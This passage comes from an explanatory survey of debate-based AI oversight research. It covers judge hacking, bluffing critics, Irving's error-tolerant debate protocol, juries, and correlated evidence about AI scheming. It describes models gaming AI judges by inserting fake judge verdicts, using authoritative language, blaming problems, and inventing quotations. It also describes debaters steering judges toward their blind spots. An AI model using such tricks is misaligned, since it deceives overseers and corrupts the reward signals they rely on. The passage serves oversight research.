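The researchers accept this because they discard the critic after training and keep only the model's ability to write a first solution. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence lawyer, who argues the case regardless of guilt. They think it is acceptable for the critic to lie as long as the proposer learns to give correct solutions.

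### How to detect judge hacking

A rising reward is good news if the solutions are improving and bad news if the judge is making more mistakes. To tell the two apart, the DeepMind researchers compared the judge's verdicts with the true answers, which they used only for measurement except in one comparison run. Their measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient:

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

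The judge accepts TP right solutions and FP wrong ones, and it rejects TN wrong solutions and FN right ones. The coefficient is 1 if every verdict is correct and 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

Suppose a proposer writes 100 solutions at two points in training, and 70 are right each time:

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions accepted | 65 of 70 | 68 of 70 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 10 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
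| Average reward | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Correlation with the truth | 0.63 | 0.29 |

The reward rose by 17 points, but the solutions did not get better. Nearly all the new approval went to wrong solutions, as the falling correlation shows.

The correlation can also fall because the proposer improves, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. If the proposer improved until 90 of its solutions were right, and the judge kept accepting right and wrong solutions at its early rates, the correlation would fall from 0.63 to about 0.53. Improvement can't explain the decline in the DeepMind baseline, because accuracy fell there too.

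The baseline model learned a crude strategy of adding fake comments from the judge or the critic to its solutions, even though the baseline had no critic. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and later almost all did. It also used authoritative language and declared problems to be flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The model trained with a critic did not develop the same habits, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally blamed the problem.

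### The peak and what came after it

The table shows the highest accuracy that each method reached on problems outside the training set.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Training on the true answers serves as an approximate ceiling. It beat the judge alone by 4.7 points, and adding a critic recovered 2.1 of them:

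(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 0.45

This is the 45% of the gap that the researchers report. The figure is rough because the ceiling comes from a single training run. If the ceiling were at the lower end of its 95% interval, 75.9%, the same improvement would close about 65% of the gap. The researchers estimate a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this estimate is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

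The difference after the peak matters more. The baseline's accuracy declined as training continued, while its reward kept rising. A developer could use an answer key to find and return to the most accurate version of the model, but developers who need an AI judge usually don't have one. With a critic, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed near its peak, so stopping late would have reduced accuracy very little.

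Some of this stability may have come from slower training, which could delay judge hacking. To keep the two roles in balance, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter in the debate runs, and only half of each batch trained the proposer. But the debate model reached a higher peak than the baseline, so it was not simply undertrained. Training the baseline at the same reduced rate would show how much the critic contributed.

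Another experiment suggests why judge hacking carries over so easily to new problems. When the researchers used only a fifth of the training problems, the model trained on true answers did noticeably worse on new problems, while the baseline's ability to score well with the judge carried over much better. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, whereas mathematical skill is more specific. If so, a model may need relatively few examples to learn a trick that works on almost any problem.

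### A rebuttal for a weaker judge

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words. It could no longer work through most problems, so it depended more on what the debaters wrote. The baseline model hacked this judge faster than before. Adding a critic helped, and letting the proposer answer the critic helped more. With this rebuttal, accuracy on new problems came close to what the normal judge had achieved with one critique.

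The critics' behaviour suggests why a reply from the proposer was useful. With the weaker judge, the critic mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the problem. Nobody challenged these claims unless the proposer replied. The judge paid more attention to the mathematics when there was a reply, although the proposer also resorted to writing in capitals and making accusations.

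Elasky and colleagues had found that rebuttals made no difference, but their critics were untrained and had nothing to gain by bluffing. The DeepMind researchers likewise saw no benefit from a rebuttal with the normal judge. A rebuttal seems to be worth including when the critic will make false claims and the judge is too weak to detect them.

### Critics that win by length

All these results depended on a word limit. In preliminary runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections until it won on almost every problem. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that accuracy then collapsed. The judge was apparently swayed by length, which may also have influenced people in the detective debates.

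The collapse makes sense if the critic wins no matter what the proposer writes. Training can improve solutions only if better ones get higher rewards than worse ones, and once every solution loses, the proposer's reward contains almost no information about which were right.

The researchers therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised longer ones, but did not limit the critic's hidden reasoning. All three limits produced similar results, though at 150 words the critic grew more aggressive and occasionally dominated. Even a restricted critic used bold type and capitals, and demanded that the judge reject solutions for "catastrophic" flaws. The limit prevented the worst outcome but did not make the critic honest. It may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error, which could take more than 150 words.

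In a further test, the researchers used the true answers to train a critic on solutions from an unchanging proposer. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but it improved slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. It could evidently recognise many errors, but persuading the judge of them was harder. The researchers suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from or that the judge was too resistant to changing its verdict.

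### A second experiment with spurious objections

Another team, from the MATS training programme, ran a similar experiment in 2026 with more mixed results. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on the harder questions in a standard set of competition problems, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The proposer's accuracy on new questions rose throughout training. With a critic, its final accuracy was between that of training with the judge alone and that of training on the true answers.

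But in the version where the proposer could reply and the critic then had the last word, the judge's agreement with the truth dropped sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to make harsh, empty objections, such as calling a correct solution "incomplete" or "not sufficient as a proof". Sometimes it first agreed with the proposer, then denounced the solution in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. A stronger judge showed the same trend, but later.

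The proposer improved even as the judge deteriorated. This can happen when the judge still accepts right solutions more often than wrong ones. Suppose 80% of solutions are right, and the judge at first accepts 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Its verdicts are correct 84% of the time. After the critic learns to object to everything, the judge accepts only 30% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones, and its verdicts are correct 42% of the time. Right solutions are now three times as likely as wrong ones to be accepted, so training continues to favour them. The training method also compares several attempts at the same problem, so lowering every reward equally has no effect.

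This agrees with the arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues, where wrong rejections did less harm than wrong acceptances. A critic that makes the judge too harsh may therefore harm the proposer less than having no critic. That critic would still be useless for checking the finished model's answers.

The two groups explain the difference between their results differently. The MATS team blamed the debate rules, because the critic always gains by persuading the judge that a solution is wrong, gains nothing by being honest, and speaks last. The DeepMind researchers pointed to the task. They said the MATS team's model could already solve and judge most of the problems before training, and that the team had then artificially weakened it by limiting how much it could write.

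Neither explanation fully fits. The DeepMind critic had the same incentive and also spoke last in the main experiment, yet its judge held up. In the MATS experiment, the stronger judge was near-perfect at the start, but the weaker judge deteriorated most. The length limits may explain more. The MATS critics could write up to 768 tokens (more than 500 words), several times the DeepMind limit, and when the DeepMind researchers removed their limit, their critic came to dominate as well. But the models, judges and problems also differed, and the MATS team showed only one random seed, so this remains a guess. The MATS team suggested penalising critics when the proposer can show that an objection is spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time.

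It is also unclear whether the critic needs training at all. The research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by generating many solutions and critiques, then selecting those that did best with the judge. On coding problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone lowered their accuracy. Adding an ordinary critic prevented this, but selecting the strongest critiques made almost no further difference. In the DeepMind team's preliminary tests, however, unchanging critics did no better than the judge alone, and the team concluded that the critic must learn alongside the proposer. Selecting from a few dozen finished solutions puts far less pressure on a critic than a long training run does. It also gives the model no chance to learn a trick on one problem and reuse it on the next, so an ordinary critic might pass Arcadia's test and still fail in training.

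### From AI judges to people

None of these training experiments used human judges, and people may have different weaknesses. A person would probably notice a solution that contained a fake verdict in their own name, but people get tired and may skip mathematics they can't follow. Carro and colleagues found that debate improved people's judgments but mostly did not improve those of weaker AI models, so results with AI judges don't reliably predict how people would respond. Those debaters had not trained against human verdicts. If they had, people might have done better or worse than AI judges.

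The DeepMind judge also came from the same family as the model it supervised and could solve two thirds of the problems on its own. A person overseeing a far more capable system would have neither advantage. The researchers also expect plausible but empty arguments to be harder to detect in subjects that, unlike mathematics, lack definite answers.

The researchers reply that AI judges are the realistic case. A single attempt at a long task can run to millions of words, too many for people to read during training, so the researchers expect developers to use current models to judge the next generation. People would then design the rules of the debate and check samples of the results. Those checks could still fail if training against an AI judge produces solutions that also mislead people. Researchers could test this by repeating the human evaluations of Wen and colleagues with wrong solutions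 from late in the baseline and debate runs, and counting how many solutions people accept from each.

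## A debate protocol designed to tolerate systematic error

In the protocols described so far, the overseer makes the final decision. A debater who is right still loses if the overseer is wrong about the deciding point, as when the biased overseer in the Codenames game dismissed a correct objection. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) offers a theoretical proposal for such cases that lets one debater overrule the human on a small share of questions. Irving, one of the inventors of debate as an oversight method, works at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body.

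### Asking a person small questions

The theory behind debate starts from breaking a hard question into easier ones. To check a long engineering report, for example, one could split it into parts, split those into smaller parts, and continue until a person could answer every remaining question, then combine the answers into a verdict on the whole report. This would take far too long, so the debaters instead argue about which branch of this tree of questions contains a mistake, and the person answers only the question at the end of that branch.

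Theorists call the person an oracle, meaning a source of answers that the procedure can consult but not inspect. Repeating a question can average out the oracle's random mistakes but not a misconception, which the procedure has to get around by asking different questions. Irving pointed out in a comment that systematic human bias could spoil even the full, slow procedure, in which case a perfect shortcut wouldn't help. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which sets out how debate could help make a system safe, also includes "good human input" among its conditions.

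A protocol can't be expected to tolerate every possible error, so Irving assumes that the oracle is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions and that nobody knows which ones.

### Bob's allowance

Irving's debate has two unequal sides. Alice argues that a claim is true, and Bob tries to refute it. The added rule works as follows:

1. Bob chooses a set of questions on which to overrule the human.
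2. The set must be small. A question drawn at random must have a probability of at most ε of belonging to it.
3. When the debate reaches a question in the set, Bob supplies whatever answer it likes. The human's answers to all other questions stand.

If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when some argument for the claim withstands every set of answers that Bob could rewrite. This protects against misconceptions because Bob can pick the questions that the human gets wrong and correct them, without having to persuade anyone that the human is mistaken. An argument that withstands every possible rewrite also withstands this one, so its conclusion must follow from the true answers.

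Suppose there are 100 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob may rewrite one of the human's answers. Alice claims that a painting dates from before 1700. If her argument depends entirely on whether the signature matches a known sample, Bob can change the human's "yes" to "no" and win. If she instead relies on a letter, an inventory and a dated copy, any two of which would establish the date, Bob can overturn only one of them, and the other two still establish the date.

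| Case | Answers supporting Alice | After Bob's best rewrite | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claim, one answer needed, human right | 1 of 1 | 0 | Bob |
| True claim, two of three needed, human right | 3 of 3 | 2 | Alice |
| False claim, two of three needed, human wrongly accepts one | 2 of 3 | 1 | Bob |
| True claim, two of three needed, human wrongly rejects one | 2 of 3 | 1 | Bob |

In the third case, Alice would have won an ordinary debate because of the human's mistake. The last case shows the rule's drawback, since a true claim loses when the human's error and Bob's rewrite add up. To be sure of winning with a true claim, Alice needs an argument that can withstand two wrong answers, such as one with four pieces of evidence, any two of which suffice.

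Irving was unsure how well the result would hold for real debaters, who have limited computing power. With that limit, Bob could use only sets of questions with a fairly short description. That may be enough for many misconceptions, since one false belief can explain a whole group of wrong answers, but scattered mistakes would be harder to describe.

### One per cent of which questions?

The allowance depends on which questions count and how likely each one is. Irving distinguishes the questions that people normally receive from those that trained debaters bring to them. The two could differ greatly, because debaters may steer towards strange questions that people rarely encounter and often get wrong.

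Suppose people are normally asked 10,000 equally likely questions and get 100 of them (1%) wrong. Training teaches the debaters to steer every debate towards 200 questions, including all 100 that people get wrong. If the allowance is 1% of the normal questions, Bob may rewrite 100 answers, half of those that now come up. That is enough to correct every mistake, but also to defeat most sound arguments. If the allowance is 1% of the questions that come up in debates, Bob may rewrite only two answers, and Alice can base false arguments on the other 98 mistakes.

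Developers can record which questions come up in debates, but Irving notes that they may not know the normal distribution. Either way, the limit on human error remains an assumption.

### A saved copy as a classifier

Bob also needs a way to specify the set, since no one could list every possible question. For this, Irving adapts cross-examination, which involves questioning a saved copy of a debater. According to UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a list of open research problems, Barnes and Christiano proposed it in 2020 after finding that debaters could win by using ambiguous language.

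In Irving's version, the researchers show Bob the claim and then save a copy of him, called Cliff. To find out whether a question belongs to the set, they ask Cliff and then reset it to its saved state, so its answers can't depend on earlier questions. Before the debate, the researchers check the size of the set by asking Cliff about randomly drawn questions. Out of 500, a copy at the 1% limit would pick about 5, while one that picks 5% would pick about 25. During the debate, Bob can set the answer to any question that Cliff picks.

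The weakness is that Cliff must work out Bob's whole plan in advance. Irving considered building the set gradually as the debate moved down the tree, but didn't see how to do it. Different branches can lead to overlapping questions, so one can't simply give each branch its own share of the allowance.

### Wei Dai's objections

The computer engineer Wei Dai asked in the comments how anyone could choose ε. An experiment can count human errors only on questions with known answers, but the protocol is meant for questions that nobody can yet answer.

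Irving gave two replies. For some questions, a larger and more expert team with more time can produce better answers, and comparing these with ordinary answers gives some idea of ε, if one knows which questions to sample. This would reveal many careless mistakes and gaps in knowledge, but not a misconception that the expert team shares. The other option, which Irving admitted "isn't amazing", is to raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task, then lower it a little. This finds roughly how much error the protocol can tolerate while the system still makes progress, which may be less than the error people actually make.

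Dai's other objection was that Bob could use the whole allowance on the few answers that matter. Dai imagined replacing the human with an oracle that knows whether any computer program will stop. Suppose Alice and Bob debate one program, and Bob may change the oracle's answers for a fraction of all possible programs. Only a tiny part of the answers bear on this program, so Bob could change them all, and Alice would have to prove the claim without the oracle. Dai asked whether this assumed that Bob chooses the set after seeing the claim, which he does in the version with Cliff.

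The same problem arises in the painting example if there are a million questions instead of 100. One per cent is then 10,000 answers, so Bob can overturn the letter, the inventory and the copy together. Only an argument that draws on a very large range of questions would survive. The allowance could instead cover only the questions that come up in debates about this painting, but people may get those questions wrong most often, which is the earlier difficulty again.

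### Penalising fragile arguments

A different protocol makes Alice lose for relying too heavily on any one answer. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, illustrate it with a claim that is true if most of the papers in a field support it. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers support it, so Alice must be wrong about at least 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 of them. Bob picks one of the supposedly supporting papers at random and has a chance of at least

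(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4

of picking a false one. But if Alice says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, a single false paper reverses the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50. The protocol lets Bob win by showing that an argument is this sensitive.

Li and colleagues measure sensitivity with a number ρ, which is 4 for the two-thirds majority. At each level of the tree, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false part, so his chance of doing so at all d levels is at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and four levels, that is 1 in 256, and about 770 repetitions would catch a lie with 95% probability. If each claim has 99 parts, the full four-level tree has about 96 million questions. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment purely as a source of answers.

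Like Irving's rule, this one favours arguments with more evidence than they need. A majority of 66 papers out of 99 remains a majority if 16 of the 66 turn out to be false. But a person still judges the final question, and Bob can't overrule that judgment. If the person wrongly trusts a statistical method, Bob may pick a paper that misuses it and lose anyway.

The proof doesn't count this as a failure, because it takes the person's answer as correct. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that formal analyses of debate treat human judgments as defining what is correct. A guarantee of this kind ensures that debate gives the verdict the person would have reached by answering every question, even if that verdict is false.

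Zhang and colleagues instead include a limit on human error in the mathematics. In their example, someone checks a conference schedule by picking requirements at random. If there are 20 requirements and the schedule breaks one, each check has a 5% chance of finding the conflict. If the person gets at most 1% of checks wrong, the chance is still at least 4%, and a bad schedule passes 75 checks less than 5% of the time. However, a good schedule might pass all 75 only 47% of the time, since a single wrong check can reject it.

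A misconception can remove the protection entirely. If the person always overlooks conflicts with one requirement, the error rate is 5%, which exactly cancels the chance of finding a conflict there, and more checks don't help. As with ε, whoever uses the method has to supply the limit on human error.

### The case for juries

UK AISI has also considered replacing the single judge with a jury. Its cognitive scientist Konstantinos Voudouris argued for this in a talk, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026), on the grounds that debaters can steer a debate towards a judge's blind spots. Voudouris called juries a partial remedy because they help when jurors' errors are fairly unrelated but can make shared biases worse.

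Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata developed the argument in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026), a paper on debates that repeatedly break a question into smaller ones. As Carro and colleagues describe it, the paper argues that what matters is how judges do on the worst claims a debater could steer them to, rather than on average. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment tested only the average case, because its debaters argued for fixed claims.

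An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a judge has misconceptions about 5% of questions, and a dishonest debater can steer the debate to any of 20 questions. The judge is right 95% of the time on average, but the chance of being wrong about at least one of the 20 is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

so the debater usually has a mistake to exploit. Now replace the judge with a jury of five that decides by majority vote:

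| Judges | Chance that the debater can find an exploitable mistake |
|---|---|
| One judge | 64% |
| Five judges with unrelated misconceptions | 2% |
| Five judges who share a fifth of their misconceptions | 19% |
| Five judges who share all their misconceptions | 64% |

If the jurors share just a fifth of their misconceptions, they all make the same mistake on 1% of questions. Even with an unlimited number of jurors, the debater would have an 18% chance of finding one of these mistakes. So a jury that looks nearly perfect on randomly chosen questions may still be easy to exploit.

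Voudouris and colleagues left open how to choose jurors, whether they should discuss the case, how to use their confidence, and whether to mix people with AI systems. Carro and colleagues' experiments give early evidence on all four questions, but their jurors did not face debaters who could choose where to attack. Irving's rule could complement a jury because it lets Bob correct a mistake that every juror makes, if such mistakes are rare enough.

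### Ten papers with one assumption

Even correct answers can lead to a wrong verdict if they all depend on the same doubtful assumption. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a UK AISI paper on using AI systems for safety research, illustrates this problem with a hypothetical example. Ten research papers each give some evidence that a new AI system is not scheming, which the paper defines as secretly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal. Together the ten papers look reassuring, but they may all be misleading if they rely on the same wrong theory of how AI systems behave.

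Suppose each paper reports one test, and a system that isn't scheming always passes. If the theory is right, a scheming system passes each test half the time. If it is wrong, a scheming system always passes. The theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, and before the tests there is a 50% chance that the system is scheming. A scheming system then passes any one test with probability 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.55. Someone who treats the ten results as independent calculates the probability of passing them all as

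0.55¹⁰ = 0.0025

and concludes that the chance of scheming is about 0.25%. But the theory is either right for all ten tests or wrong for all ten, so the true probability is

0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1 = 0.101

which leaves a 9.2% chance of scheming. More tests based on the same theory could never bring it below 9.1%.

Bowkis and colleagues name three sources of such connections. AI systems may share training data and weights, human reviewers may share biases, and research projects may share methods and assumptions. Some connections are obvious, such as when two papers use the same technique, but others are unknown. A group of papers can even have dependencies when no two of them are related. Selecting a few key papers would simplify the problem, but developers would then have to trust whichever AI system made the selection.

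They argue that existing oversight protocols have no good way to combine evidence like this. Debate typically breaks a claim into steps that, if all correct, prove it. A safety assessment instead has to combine probabilities that depend on one another. Some of the smaller questions also remain matters of judgment on which experts disagree, such as how relevant an experiment on one model is to another. Breaking up the task is still useful if these questions are easier to judge than the original one, but it is unknown whether they are. UK AISI lists the independence of evidence as an open problem.

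Irving's rule helps with part of this because it doesn't require errors to be independent. Bob may rewrite a whole group of related answers if the group fits within the allowance. In the painting example, a misconception that affected the letter, the inventory and the copy would cover 3% of the questions, so ε would have to be at least 3%. But the rule gives no method for combining uncertain answers into a probability.

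### Measuring ε in a sandwiching experiment

Dai's objection about missing ground truth doesn't apply in a sandwiching experiment, because researchers have the correct answers. They could train AI debaters to win, record the small questions that the debates reach, and ask many overseers to answer a random sample of them. An error would count as systematic if most overseers gave the same wrong answer. To show with 95% confidence that such errors affect no more than 1% of questions, researchers would need to find none in a sample of about 300. With 20 overseers per question, that would take 6,000 judgments.

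The researchers would need to measure ε repeatedly during training, because it might rise as debaters learn where people go wrong, and compare the results with those for ordinary questions. They would also need to know how many of the overseers' errors Cliff picks out, and how often true claims have an argument that survives Bob's rewrites. Without the last figure, a protocol that rejected every claim would look safe. The full test would require AI debaters, because it involves saving and resetting copies of a debater, which is impossible with people.

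No published experiment appears to have measured ε in this way or tested Irving's rule with people. UK AISI suggests testing how small changes in people's answers affect oversight protocols, and says it knows of no earlier work on the question. It adds that nobody has tested prover-estimator debate, a newer protocol, with people. *Can we trust the judge?* proposes using signal detection theory to model judges' errors in debates. Bowkis and colleagues suggest comparing new protocols with existing ones, and giving non-experts tasks that have complex links between pieces of evidence but that experts can check.

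Earlier experiments provide only indirect evidence. Misled judges were wrong far more than 1% of the time, but they judged whole claims rather than the small questions judges would answer under Irving's protocol. The closest test of small questions may be a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. According to Zhang and colleagues, the judges could identify some invalid arguments, but their assessments of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.
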